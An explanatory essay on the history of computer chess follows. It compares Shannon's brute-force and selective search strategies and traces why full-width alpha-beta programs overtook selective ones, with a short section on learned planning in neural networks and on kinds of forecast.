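# Brute force and selective search in computer chess, and what the debate teaches about forecasting learned planning

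## What were the two ways to make a computer play chess?

From 1950 until the 1990s, people who worked on computer chess disagreed about what a strong program would need. Many held that it must pick out a few promising moves and study only those, as human players do. Others thought that a fast enough machine could win by examining every legal move. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, described both approaches in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), eight years before anyone reported a complete working program. He granted that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that work on it would help with harder problems such as translation, logical deduction and military decisions.

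### Game trees and minimax

Both approaches start from the game tree, the branching set of all continuations from a position. One move by one side is a ply, a term that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. White's move and Black's reply make two plies, but chess players usually count them as one move. Shannon did too, which can make older papers confusing.

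A practical chess program has to stop searching at some point and estimate how good the position is. In principle, a machine could follow every branch to the end of the game and work backwards to the best first move, but Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some 10^120 continuations, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

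The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's example gave a side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn (doubled, backward or isolated), added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracted the opponent's total. If White is a knight ahead, two pawns behind and has five more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.5, or +1.5. Shannon offered the weights as rough guesses.

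To turn such scores into a choice of move, a program has to allow for the opponent. Suppose White can play A, B or C, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions from White's side:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +3, +2 | +1 |
| B | −2, +4, +5 | −2 |
| C | +6, 0, +3 | 0 |

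Black will pick the lowest number in whichever row White chooses, so White should play A, whose lowest number is the highest of the three. The best score is the +6 under C, but Black has no reason to allow it. Working back from the deepest positions to the present one, the program takes the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where it moves itself. This rule is called minimax, and it works the same way at any depth.

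### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can get the same answer, A, by scoring only six of the nine positions. Suppose it works through the table from left to right and top to bottom. After it scores the three replies to A, it has established that White can secure +1. The first reply to B scores −2. Black can choose that reply, so B is worse than A whatever the other replies score, and the program skips the +4 and the +5. The first reply to C scores +6, but the second scores 0. C is therefore worth at most 0, which is less than +1, and the program skips the last reply.

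This is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program's side has already secured, +1 in the example. Beta is the matching limit for the opponent and comes into play in deeper trees. The method discards a branch only after proving that it cannot change the result, so the chosen move is as good as plain minimax's at the same depth. Several people developed the method independently. Marsland mentions John McCarthy's group at MIT, a 1958 paper by Newell, Shaw and Simon, and Brudno's 1963 paper, which was apparently the first thorough treatment.

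How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the program had looked first at the reply to C that scores 0, it would have needed only five evaluations. If it had taken White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have needed all nine. Programmers therefore try likely good moves first, such as captures or moves that have just refuted a move elsewhere in the tree. A poor guess about order slows the search but doesn't change its result.

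For a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D plies, perfect ordering brings the number of end positions down from W^D to

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round half of D up and down. With three moves and two plies that gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example. Marsland puts the average for chess at about 35 moves per position, and at that width the saving is enormous:

| Depth in plies | End positions under plain minimax | Minimum under alpha-beta |
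|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |

With perfect move ordering, the effective branching factor, which is how many times the work multiplies with each extra ply, falls from 35 to about 6. Searching four plies then takes only twice as much work as searching two plies without pruning. No program orders its moves perfectly, so the figures for real programs fall between the two columns.

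### Shannon's Type A and Type B

Shannon used the name Type A for a strategy that follows every continuation to a fixed depth, and he thought it would be slow and weak. Searching three moves by each side, or six plies, would take about a billion evaluations by his estimate, which did not assume alpha-beta. Even at one microsecond per evaluation, which he called very optimistic, the machine would spend more than 16 minutes on each move. It would be weak because six plies is not far to look ahead, and because a fixed-depth search can stop in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen takes Black's, White appears to be nine points ahead, although Black recaptures on the next ply.

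Shannon's Type B strategy made two changes. The program would follow forcing lines until the position was quiet, meaning roughly that no piece could be captured for a net gain. It would also use a second function to decide which moves to explore. Checks, captures and attacks would score high and defensive moves lower, and the score a move needed would rise with depth, so the search tree would narrow.

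Selective search appealed partly because of evidence about people. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the session Shannon cites, the master considered 44 positions. A Type A program would examine a billion, which suggested that it wasted an immense amount of work. Shannon supposed that a program would be much more efficient still if it stored the typical situations a master knows, such as standard sacrifices and mating patterns. He complained that even his improved strategy relied too much on "brute force", a phrase later applied to Type A. He still thought computers should calculate more than people do, with a little selection to limit the number of positions, because they were fast and accurate but poor at recognition.

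Alpha-beta undercuts the arithmetic in this argument. At Shannon's figure of 30 moves per position, a perfectly ordered six-ply search needs about 54,000 evaluations, which take about a twentieth of a second at his assumed speed. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page attributes Shannon's and other early programmers' preference for Type B to de Groot's influence and to their not considering alpha-beta.

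Most early programs were selective. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy* page lists how many moves some of them kept. Alex Bernstein's program kept seven at each of four plies, and Mac Hack, an MIT program of the 1960s, kept fifteen at each of the first two plies, then nine, then fewer. Seven moves over four plies lead to 2,401 end positions, almost the same as the 2,449 that perfectly ordered alpha-beta needs with all 35 moves in play. The selective program has ignored four moves out of five at every turn, while the full-width program has missed nothing within its four plies. This comparison favors full-width search, since perfect ordering is unattainable and a selective program can use alpha-beta too (seven moves per position would then need as few as 97 evaluations). Selection could still save a great deal of time, but with alpha-beta a program could reach a useful depth without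 it.

In selective search, the screening function may discard a crucial move. Shannon recognized this risk, noting that a move that puts a piece where the opponent can take it looks bad at first but is often very strong. If the mistake happens near the root of the tree, searching deeper elsewhere cannot correct it. Four decades later, Marsland judged that methods for discarding moves in advance were generally unreliable, though he thought sound ones might yet be found.

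In practice, few programs were purely one type or the other. The "brute force" programs examined every move to a set depth, then continued selectively with a quiescence search, which followed captures, replies to check and sometimes a few other forcing moves until the position settled. Many programs also extended a line by one ply for each check in it. Both techniques are versions of Shannon's first improvement. Without a good version, a full-width program suffers from the horizon effect, in which it plays delaying moves that push an inevitable loss just beyond its search depth. Marsland shows a position where Black is bound to lose the queen. Even an eight-ply search may have Black give up four pawns in turn, each briefly blocking the attack, and score the result as if the queen were safe.

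So Type A and Type B are better understood as two ends of a range. A program's place in that range depends on how much of the tree it discards on judgement and how much on proof. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, most present programs are closer to Type A, with some selective features.

### How chess measures strength

Chess has an unusually good scale for comparing approaches, the Elo rating, which rises and falls with a player's results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. In the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 76 percent, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points to 92 percent.

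After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected score, multiplied by a constant that is 10 for established strong players. If such a player is rated 200 points above the opponent, a win adds 2.4 points and a loss subtracts 7.6. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by games against each other or against common opponents, so a rating from a website or a computer tournament does not translate point for point into a FIDE rating. As a rough guide, Marsland notes that players who reached 2500 on the United States federation's scale could reasonably hope to become grandmasters.

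### Planning that comes from training

In the programs described so far, people wrote both the search and the evaluation function. Later systems acquired some or all of this by training. Learned planning is choosing actions by considering their future consequences, using a procedure that at least partly came from training. The planning part of this definition follows *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which sets three conditions: the system forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A network that plays a knight fork only because the position resembles ones it was trained on doesn't meet these conditions, even if the move is good.

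Learned planning takes three forms, which differ in where the looking ahead happens. In one, used by DeepMind's AlphaZero, a trained network suggests moves and scores positions while hand-written code builds the search tree. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, replaced the network with a language model, and their system reached grandmaster strength in chess while considering only about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

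Another is internal look-ahead, which happens inside the network's own computation, without a search program or written-out steps. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that normally combines a network with a search. They removed the search and studied only the policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being the right one.

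Internal look-ahead is hard to define. Researchers can often predict a model's future output from its internal activity, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this would also be possible for a model that merely recited the even numbers. For language models, they also require that an internal representation of a later word cause the model to produce that word and shape the words leading up to it. If a model is about to call someone "an accountant", the representation of "accountant" should be part of the reason it writes "an" instead of "a".

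The remaining form is the steps a model writes out before answering, often called a chain of thought. Schultz and colleagues trained a model to write an entire search tree as text and then name its move. They call this "internal" search because no outside program controls it, but it differs from internal look-ahead, which leaves no text to read. According to *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), leading laboratories train overwhelmingly on predicting the next word or on explicit chains of thought, not on objectives designed to produce hidden reasoning. Any internal look-ahead in their models is therefore likely to be a by-product.

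### Two kinds of forecast

People who made predictions about computer chess were often answering different questions. An outcome forecast is about when computers will reach a given level of performance. Marsland reports that at a conference panel in 1984, Monty Newborn expected a computer to be the unassailed expert on chess in five years, while Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt said about the end of the century. A method forecast is about which technique will achieve that performance. Shannon made a method forecast when he wrote that he believed knowledge of typical positions would make for a much more efficient program, and he gave no date.

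Someone can be right about how well a machine plays and badly wrong about how it chooses its moves, and different evidence settles each question. IBM's Deep Blue showed how well it could play when it beat the world champion in 1997, but finding out how it chose its moves required looking at its design. Programmers who write a chess program by hand can explain how it searches, but even the people who built a trained network may not know whether it plans, and they have to find out by experiment.

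## Why did many researchers expect humanlike selective search to win?

Early computers were so slow that examining every legal move to a useful depth looked hopeless. Alex Bernstein's program of about 1957, according to History of Information the first complete chess program, ran on an IBM 704 and could beat an inexperienced player. It took about eight minutes over each move. Since it kept seven moves at each of four plies, that comes to about five end positions a second. Searching six plies at the same speed would have taken the following times, assuming 35 legal moves in every position:

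| Moves examined at each ply | Plain minimax | Alpha-beta with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | Nearly 12 years | About 5 hours |
| Only 7 | 6.5 hours | About 2 minutes |

Alpha-beta greatly reduces the search in both rows, but the selective program is still more than a hundred times faster, and its lead grows with depth. Researchers who knew about alpha-beta therefore still had good reason to prefer selection, provided a program could tell which seven moves to keep. Chess masters seemed to show that this was possible.

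### The evidence from chess masters

Adriaan de Groot, whose thinking-aloud sessions had impressed Shannon, also compared masters with weaker players. According to *Chunks in expert memory*, he found no large differences in how deeply they searched, how many moves they considered or what search methods they used. But when he showed them a position from a master game for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it, the masters did far better. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. He concluded that skill depended largely on perception trained by years of practice.

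In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether masters simply had better memories by placing the same numbers of pieces on the board at random. Masters recalled these positions no better than weaker players did. Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees a real position as a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. If short-term memory holds only about five chunks, a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing about four in each. Simon and a colleague estimated from a computer simulation that a master needs to know at least 50,000 chunks, though critics thought this too many.

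This suggested a way to build a chess program. If familiar patterns bring good moves to mind, a program with enough patterns could find those moves without trying all the others. It would still have to look ahead to check them, and Chase and Simon did not claim that masters could do without search. The weakness in this reasoning is that it applies findings about people to machines. People can examine only a few positions in the time they have, so a strong human player has to be selective. The experiments showed how people play well under that limit, but a computer has different limits, so its best method could differ too.

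### Programs that chose their moves

The early selective programs had far less knowledge than a master. Bernstein's program used a plausible-move generator, a routine that went through questions in a fixed order, including whether the king was in check, whether either side could win material, and whether castling was possible. Each question produced some moves, and the routine stopped when it had seven.

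Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. With Cliff Shaw, they organized their 1958 program around goals, such as keeping the material balance, controlling the center and developing the pieces. Each goal had a generator that proposed moves to serve it, and the program looked for a move that was good enough, not necessarily the best. The three argued that extra work on each position soon reduces the total work as a search deepens, because it slows the growth of the tree. For example, if careful analysis takes ten times as long per position but cuts the branching factor from 6 to 3, the tree is 16 times smaller after four plies, which more than offsets the extra time, and about a thousand times smaller after ten.

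Alan Kotok and other MIT students wrote a program under John McCarthy that considered only four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at each of the next two, and then one. In a match in 1966 and 1967, it lost 3–1 to a program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, which examined every move to a depth of three or five plies. This was early evidence against selective search, but both programs played weakly and the match had only four games.

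Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, made a much bigger impression. It considered more moves than Kotok's program and used about fifty rules of thumb to rank them. It entered human tournaments and, as Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, reports, soon earned a Class C rating, a little below the median for tournament players. (On the United States scale, Class C runs from 1400 to 1599 and Class A from 1800 to 1999. Masters start at 2200.)

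### Berliner's diagnosis

Hans Berliner was unusually well placed to compare programs with masters. He was world correspondence chess champion from 1965 to 1968 and wrote his thesis at Carnegie Mellon under Newell, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Hans Berliner* page. He had also written a program in Mac Hack's style and served as a subject in Chase and Simon's experiments.

Between 1968 and 1973, no program held a stable rating above Class C. Berliner took this as a sign that the prevailing design was near its limits. He had gone further in a 1973 conference paper, *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, where he said he had demonstrated that programs with this design could not be extended to Master level.

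The leading programs Berliner criticized, Mac Hack and one from Northwestern University, already discarded many moves. He thought the annual tournaments of the Association for Computing Machinery had convincingly shown that such programs were better than ones that searched everything. He wanted programs to be much more selective, examining far fewer positions and analyzing each one more. The flat ratings alone could not show whether he was right, because they were equally consistent with the programs discarding too many good moves. The Northwestern programmers had already switched to full-width search in Chess 4.0.

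Berliner argued that brute force could not search deeply enough to match a master. In his experience, a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. One of his examples was a 19-ply combination, starting with a queen sacrifice, that a former world champion had found while playing 20 games at once. Berliner believed that 99 percent of masters would solve it. The best programs searched about five plies, and he estimated that every two extra plies took 20 times as long. At that rate, going from five plies to 14 would take about 700,000 times as long, turning a three-minute search into a four-year one.

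He also thought a good program should spend perhaps ten times as long on each position, which left it about 5,000 positions per move. To reach 14 plies with 5,000 positions, it would need an effective branching factor below 1.9. Mac Hack and the Northwestern program had factors of 5 to 6.

This calculation was sound for the machines of the time, but it relied on the assumption that a program must look as far ahead as a master to play as well as one. Berliner's reason was that a program that could not look ten plies ahead would be exposed to every ten-ply threat. He granted that it could counter most of these threats, but thought it would have to make some concession each time. Experiments were needed to determine how much these concessions would hurt the program over a whole game.

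### The horizon effect

Berliner argued that greater search depth alone would not be enough, because delaying moves could still hide a loss beyond the search horizon. Other programmers had noticed this effect, but the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's credits him as the first to appreciate it rigorously.

In one of his examples, a program searching three plies has a bishop under attack. If the bishop retreats at once, Black advances a pawn and traps it, and the search shows that the bishop will be lost. So the program considers pushing a pawn of its own first. Black's best reply is to take that pawn, and then the bishop retreats. Those moves use up the three plies, and the quiescence search takes over. It examines only captures, so it misses the pawn advance that traps the bishop, and the program scores the line as losing only a pawn.

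On the next move, Black's threat is still there. The program looks for something else to give up, perhaps a rook for a bishop, and its position gets steadily worse. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain too early because a larger one lies beyond its search. In his example, White has a pawn close to promotion. Advancing it immediately wins Black's knight for the pawn, but White must then force checkmate with only a bishop and knight, which is difficult. If White first makes two bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, the pawn becomes a queen and the win is easy. A program that searches three plies finds only the immediate gain, so it advances the pawn at once.

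Greenblatt partly addressed this by having the program search two plies further whenever it found a new best line. The program can then see a threat that takes one move to carry out, such as the pawn advance against the bishop, but it can still miss a slower one. Berliner wanted the search to continue until every feature that mattered to the evaluation had settled, including trapped pieces and control of open files. Without this, he wrote, a program would never play Master chess, and probably not Class A chess.

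That conclusion goes beyond the examples. They prove that a program with a fixed depth can make this kind of mistake at any depth, but not that such mistakes would still be common enough to matter at eight or ten plies. Berliner accepted that every player, human or machine, has some maximum depth. He asked only that it be deep enough for nearly all the effects under investigation to have died out. In principle, a program could also increase that depth by searching everything faster.

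### What CAPS-II did differently

Berliner accepted using search to verify that a proposed move worked, but objected to using it for discovery, that is, trying moves one after another to find out which were worth proposing. In one of his positions, Black has only one defense against a threat of mate. A conventional program keeps trying ordinary moves and finding the same mate, and may go through half the legal moves before it reaches the defense. Alpha-beta and good move ordering let the program reject each failed move quickly, but it doesn't use the failure to work out what a defense would have to do.

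CAPS-II, short for Chess as Problem Solving, used failed lines to guide its search. When a line ended badly, the program recorded which enemy pieces had moved, which squares they had crossed and what they had attacked. It then checked whether its own last move could have caused the trouble. If not, the threat must have existed already, and the program generated only moves that might stop it, for example by moving the target, blocking a path or guarding a square. Berliner called this routine the Causality Facility. *A Representation and Some Mechanisms for a Problem Solving Chess Program* (Berliner, 1975), a shorter account of the thesis, emphasizes recognizing situations and dealing with them explicitly.

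The program also worked on one kind of problem at a time. In an aggressive state it generated captures, double attacks and attacks on pieces with few escape squares. Other states dealt with checks, immediately visible threats, and threats revealed only by the search. As a result, half of the positions in its trees led to only one further position. The branching factor was between 1.5 and 3, and Berliner regularly let the program search ten plies deep, although it processed only about four or five positions a second.

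### How well it worked

Berliner tested CAPS-II on 200 problems from *Win at Chess*, a collection of combinations from master games, with five minutes for each. CAPS-II solved about 47 percent. TECH, a program by James Gillogly that examined every legal move, scored a few percentage points lower, and a human Class A player did clearly better than either.

The two programs solved different problems. Berliner measured the depth of each solution to its last move that was not a capture, since TECH followed captures automatically. Grouping his results by depth, and leaving out four problems on which he gave partial credit, gives these totals:

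| Depth of solution in plies | Problems | Solved by TECH | Solved by CAPS-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 87 | 82 | 55 |
| 5 | 28 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 or more | 81 | 0 | 24 |

Berliner thought the conclusions from this comparison were probably the most important in the thesis. The comparison is good evidence that selection can reach solutions that a full-width search cannot reach in the same time. But CAPS-II missed more than a third of the shallow problems, nearly all of which TECH solved. A faster computer would also let TECH solve deeper problems with no new chess knowledge, whereas improving CAPS-II would often require a programmer to work out which idea it lacked and add it.

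The test also favored CAPS-II, because Berliner had designed many of its features with problems from this book in mind. He then tried CAPS-II on 43 other positions, from games in which the Northwestern program had won the first three computer championships. CAPS-II found the right move in 65 percent of them. The Northwestern program had found it in 75 percent of the positions where it was to move, though CAPS-II solved five that the Northwestern program had missed.

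CAPS-II did much worse in full games. It lost both its games against TECH, even though it averaged about six minutes a move and TECH searched only three plies in about 20 seconds. In the first game, CAPS-II captured a pawn because it calculated that this would win material, but its search missed a queen move that defended two black rooks at once. The program had generated that reply but scored it as defending only one rook, so the score was too low for the program to search it.

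The second game shows more clearly how one mistake in selection could undo the rest of the search. CAPS-II avoided a horizon error that TECH made, won a piece and reached a winning position, but then began to make mistakes. Near the end, it examined a rook move that would have saved the game. Several plies into that line, its king had to recapture a queen, and the same king move would also protect a knight. The program counted the recapture but not the protection, so it discarded the king move and concluded that the rook move lost material. It searched again with a lower expected score and found the king move. But by then it had set its alpha-beta limits on the assumption that it must lose about three pawns' worth of material, so it rejected the good result as impossible. It played another move and TECH checkmated it.

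Berliner acknowledged that CAPS-II played worse than even his own earlier program. He attributed this to missing knowledge and inconsistency, and thought he could fix both without making the search trees much larger. The branching factor had stayed roughly the same as he improved the program, which gave this view some support. But the more heavily a program prunes, the more it depends on each judgement being correct. Berliner noticed this too, and remarked after the second game that when one part of the program made a mistake, the other parts often could not make up for it.

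### What Berliner expected next

In his last chapter, Berliner proposed that programs store conclusions from a search as lemmas. Suppose a rook can take a pawn, but the capture allows a check that wins the rook. CAPS-II would try the capture, reject it, make a harmless check, and then try the same capture again. A lemma would record that the capture fails as long as certain pieces stay where they are and certain squares stay empty or unguarded. The program could then ignore the capture until one of those conditions changed. Berliner also wanted themes, which would connect moves to a longer plan. He had not yet programmed either idea.

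Berliner based some of these proposals on his own thinking. He wrote down his thoughts during the 60 to 90 seconds he took to solve a difficult position. He kept finding that Black's king escaped across one particular square. When he saw a queen check that forced Black to block that square, he remembered the earlier failures and solved the position almost at once. CAPS-II could not reason from its failures in this way, but it found the queen check immediately, whereas Berliner and other good players had trouble seeing it. He suspected that people concentrate on one part of the board to avoid overloading their short-term memory, a problem a computer need not have. So even his own comparison suggested that some human selectivity was a handicap that a program had no reason to copy.

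Berliner expected further progress to come from describing chess in more and more abstract terms. Each level of description would limit how well a program could play, and the program would need a new level to get past that limit. He thought this should eventually let programs equal and exceed the best human players, but he gave no date. He also said that adding chess knowledge was unlikely to help until programs had better ways to represent it and to organize their search. Once they did, producing a world champion might only require a way for the program to acquire knowledge from experience.

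Berliner suggested three tests of whether a program was ready to face good human players. It should delay winning material when waiting would win more, carry out a long-range plan in a simple endgame, and continue the ideas behind its opening moves after leaving its stored openings. These tests concern how a program plays, and a program could fail some of them and still beat good players, so they do not directly measure the strength Berliner wanted to predict.

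### Pioneer and PARADISE

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and electrical engineer, had an even more ambitious plan to make a computer think like a master. He described it in *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning* (1970), and his group in Moscow worked on a program called Pioneer. Pioneer started from a target, such as an enemy piece, and traced the paths by which its own pieces could attack it. Then it added the pieces that could help or interfere along those paths and ignored the rest of the board. Pioneer solved some composed endgame studies with small search trees, but it never became competitive at full games.

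David Wilkins at Stanford took on a narrower task with PARADISE, which he described in *Using Patterns and Plans in Chess* (1980). Its many rules recognized patterns and suggested plans, such as luring away a defender so that another piece could give mate. A plan could guide the search for several plies before the program needed another slow analysis of the position. PARADISE had no fixed depth limit and found combinations as deep as 19 plies. It examined only tens or hundreds of positions, about as many as a human master, while many other programs examined thousands or hundreds of thousands.

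PARADISE did the kind of search Berliner had hoped for, but only in sharp middlegame positions. Wilkins, like Berliner, used problems from *Win at Chess*, where every position contains a winning idea. Most positions in a real game do not, so a player also has to recognize when there is nothing to find and choose a sensible quiet move, which PARADISE did not attempt.

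## Why did full-width search overtake selective search?

Whole games were a harder test for selective programs than collections of problems, because a single oversight can lose the game. Selective programs won some important tournament games against full-width programs and once tied for first in a world championship, but by 1980 few remained.

### Moscow against Stanford

The Moscow institute's program did better with deeper search in the match it won against Kotok's program in 1966 and 1967. A group at the institute, known as ITEP, had challenged McCarthy, who was by then at Stanford. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match* page, the Soviet program ran on the weaker computer. It searched three plies in the first two games, and both were drawn under a rule that stopped play at move 40, since neither program could handle an endgame. It searched five plies in the other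 two games and won both, one of them in 19 moves.

The American program searched deeper, to eight plies, but it kept so few moves that its tree had only 48 end positions. A full-width search of five plies has at least 44,099, even with perfect alpha-beta pruning. In the 19-move game, the American program moved a knight from square to square to escape attack until a pawn trapped it. Much better moves were available when the program blundered, so its plausible-move generator had evidently failed to propose them. Botvinnik, who favored selective search himself, remarked that the machine "threw out the baby with the bath water".

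The American program's rules for selecting moves were crude, so the match showed that bad selection could waste an eight-ply search, but it didn't show whether a program with good selection would have won.

### Why Slate and Atkin gave up selection

The selective versions of Northwestern University's chess program, up to Chess 3.6, won the first three championships of the Association for Computing Machinery, from 1970 to 1972, but its main authors, David Slate and Larry Atkin, expected its luck to end soon. In remarks that the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* page reproduces, they compared the program to a dinosaur and rated its play low Class C.

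Slate and Atkin's main complaint about their program was how it chose moves. It scored moves with the same primitive evaluation function it used for positions at the end of the search, and explored only those with the best scores. It was therefore likely to discard strong sacrifices, a risk Shannon had pointed out. Other programs chose moves in much the same way, but Slate and Atkin had grown increasingly dissatisfied with the method. The code was also a mess, and they had trouble even finding the evaluation function in the listing.

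In 1973, after a suggestion from Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, David Slate and Larry Atkin rewrote their chess program and replaced selective search with full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Berliner had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same weak programs.

Chess 4.0 won the 1973 championship a few months later, with little testing or tuning. Counting the selective versions, the Northwestern program won eight of the first ten North American championships, and Chess 4.6 won all four of its games at the 1977 world championship. This record does not isolate the effect of full-width search, because Slate and Atkin had also changed nearly everything else. The program also kept moving to faster computers. As it did, its rating climbed steadily and passed 2000 in 1979, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues,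 1990). Its design lasted, and in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, described all modern chess programs as clones of Chess 4.5 "in one way or another".

### How deep search became affordable

Chess 4.x combined alpha-beta with two techniques that became standard. One was iterative deepening, in which the program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two plies, then three, and so on until its time runs out. Starting over adds little work because the last search is much larger than all the earlier ones combined. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, the earlier searches together add about 20 percent.

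Searching again and again, one ply deeper each time, means the program always has a move ready. That matters in a tournament, where it may have two hours for 40 moves and cannot predict how long an eight-ply search will take. The earlier searches also improve the move order. The best line from the six-ply search is a good guess at the best line for seven plies, so the program tries it first, and alpha-beta can then reject the alternatives more quickly.

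The other technique was the transposition table, which stores results for positions the program has already searched. Playing the same moves in a different order often leads to the same position. Suppose each side has three moves that do not interfere with one another. White can play its three in six orders, and Black can do the same, so 36 lines lead to one position. Without a table, a program may analyze that position many times.

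For each position, the table records the score, the depth of the search behind it and the best move found. It also records whether the score is exact or only an upper or lower limit, because alpha-beta often stops searching a position once it has proved that the exact score can't change the choice of move. When the program reaches the position again, it can often reuse the result if the earlier search was deep enough. If not, it tries the stored move first. Each round of iterative deepening therefore fills the table with good first guesses for the next. Marsland and Björnsson (1997) report in *From MiniMax to Manhattan* that a program using both the table and iterative deepening often examines fewer positions in total than one that searches straight to the final depth.

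Mac Hack already had a table of this kind in the 1960s, but a large one takes a lot of memory. The ITEP group's computer had only about 24,000 bytes, according to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* (2000) by Michael Brudno (not the Brudno who wrote on alpha-beta in 1963). Selective programs could use both techniques too, but the techniques mattered more to full-width programs, whose main weakness was that they could not search very deeply.

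### Chaos and Belle

Chess 4.0 was the favorite at the first World Computer Chess Championship, in Stockholm in 1974, but lost in the second round to Chaos, a selective program. The Game-AI Forum's *1st World Computer Chess Championship* page lists Kaissa, by members of the ITEP group, with four wins out of four in the final standings, and Chaos, Chess 4.0 and Ribbit, a Canadian program, with three points each.

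One game is weak evidence of which program was stronger, but Chaos had other good results. It scored 2.5 out of 4 at the 1977 championship and tied for first in 1980. Another selective program, Awit from the University of Alberta, tied for second in 1983. So for about a decade after Slate and Atkin switched to full-width search, a good selective program could still compete with most full-width ones.

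In 1980, Chaos tied with Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories with special circuits to generate moves and help evaluate positions. Belle won the playoff convincingly, and Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. In 1983, Belle became the first program to earn a United States master rating.

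Belle had special-purpose circuits, so the playoff did not compare the two methods on equal computers. But full-width search was much easier to build into circuits, because generating every legal move is a simple task that never changes. A plausible-move generator like Bernstein's, or Berliner's Causality Facility, contained many special rules that its programmer kept revising, and each revision could have required a new circuit.

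### What a discarded move costs

A poor guess about which moves look promising can lose the game for a selective program, but it only slows down a full-width alpha-beta search. Michael Brudno gives the example of a generator that picks the right move four times out of five. A selective program that relies on it blunders every fifth move. A full-width program with the same generator still finds the right move the fifth time, after a longer search.

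Even a far better selector would often overlook the best move at least once in a game. Suppose a program overlooks it 3 percent of the time, independently on each move. Over 40 moves, it would have about a 30 percent chance (0.97^40) of never doing so, which means it would overlook the best move at least once in about 70 percent of games. To reduce that to 10 percent, it would have to overlook the best move no more than about once in 380 moves.

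Selecting moves deeper in the tree creates the same difficulty. If a program has a 97 percent chance of keeping the right move at each ply, it has only a 74 percent chance of keeping all ten moves of a ten-ply combination, the kind of long combination selective search was supposed to be good at finding.

These figures make selection look somewhat worse than it was, because the second-best move is often nearly as good as the best. Full-width programs also missed everything beyond their horizon, but a program that examines every move for six plies can overlook only what is further away than that. A selective program can overlook a threat one or two moves away, as CAPS-II's failures on shallow problems had shown. Almost any opponent can punish a shallow mistake, but to exploit a deep one, the opponent has to see further than the program does. In the tournaments of the 1970s, most opponents were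 other programs with similar limits.

Faster computers increased the advantage of full-width search. On a computer six times as fast, a full-width program can search about one ply deeper, but a selective program whose rules wrongly reject a move will still reject it. Its programmers can use the extra speed to consider more moves at each position, but this makes the program less selective.

Full-width programs were also easier to test. Alpha-beta should give the same score as plain minimax, so a programmer can run both on one position and look for a bug if the scores differ. There is no equivalent check for a plausible-move generator, and its failures tend to turn up one at a time in games. Brudno describes how such failures frustrated Botvinnik, whose program would attack a weakness in the opponent's position but miss a checkmate in two moves. A special case for checkmates fixed that, but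 then the program failed to take an undefended piece, and after that was fixed, another problem appeared. Yet Botvinnik's method could find the start of a combination from his 1938 game against José Raúl Capablanca that won 12 moves later, which Fritz 2, a strong program of the 1990s, could not find.

### From Cray Blitz to Deep Thought

Like Slate and Atkin, Robert Hyatt and his colleagues switched from selective to full-width search. Their program Blitz had originally discarded some moves in every position, but Marsland reports that the time this saved was often not worth the risk. Once they had a Cray supercomputer, they could examine every move and still keep most of their chess knowledge that was slow to compute. The new version, Cray Blitz, won the world computer chess championship in 1983 and again in 1986, when it beat Hitech in the last round and won on a tiebreak.

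Berliner had argued that brute force could not search deeply enough to match a master. A decade later, he was competing with his own machine, Hitech, which had 64 chips for generating moves, one for each square of the board. Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, recalls that Belle led until Cray Blitz and Hitech caught up in the mid-1980s.

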